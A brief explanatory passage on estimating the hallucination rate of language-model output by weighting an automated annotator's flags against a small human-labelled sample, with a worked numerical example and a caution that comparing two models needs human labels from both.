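The method sets λ, the weight given to the annotator's labels, to reduce random error. Suppose people find hallucinations in 12% of 200 sentences, while the annotator flags 15% of those sentences and 17% of the whole collection. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 12% + 0.5 × (17% − 15%) = 13%. If the annotator is poor, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. The method stayed accurate in the simulations where the shared correction failed.

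Even a comparison of two models requires human-labelled sentences from both. Without them, a lower rate of flagged sentences could mean either that one model hallucinates less or that the annotator misses more of its errors.
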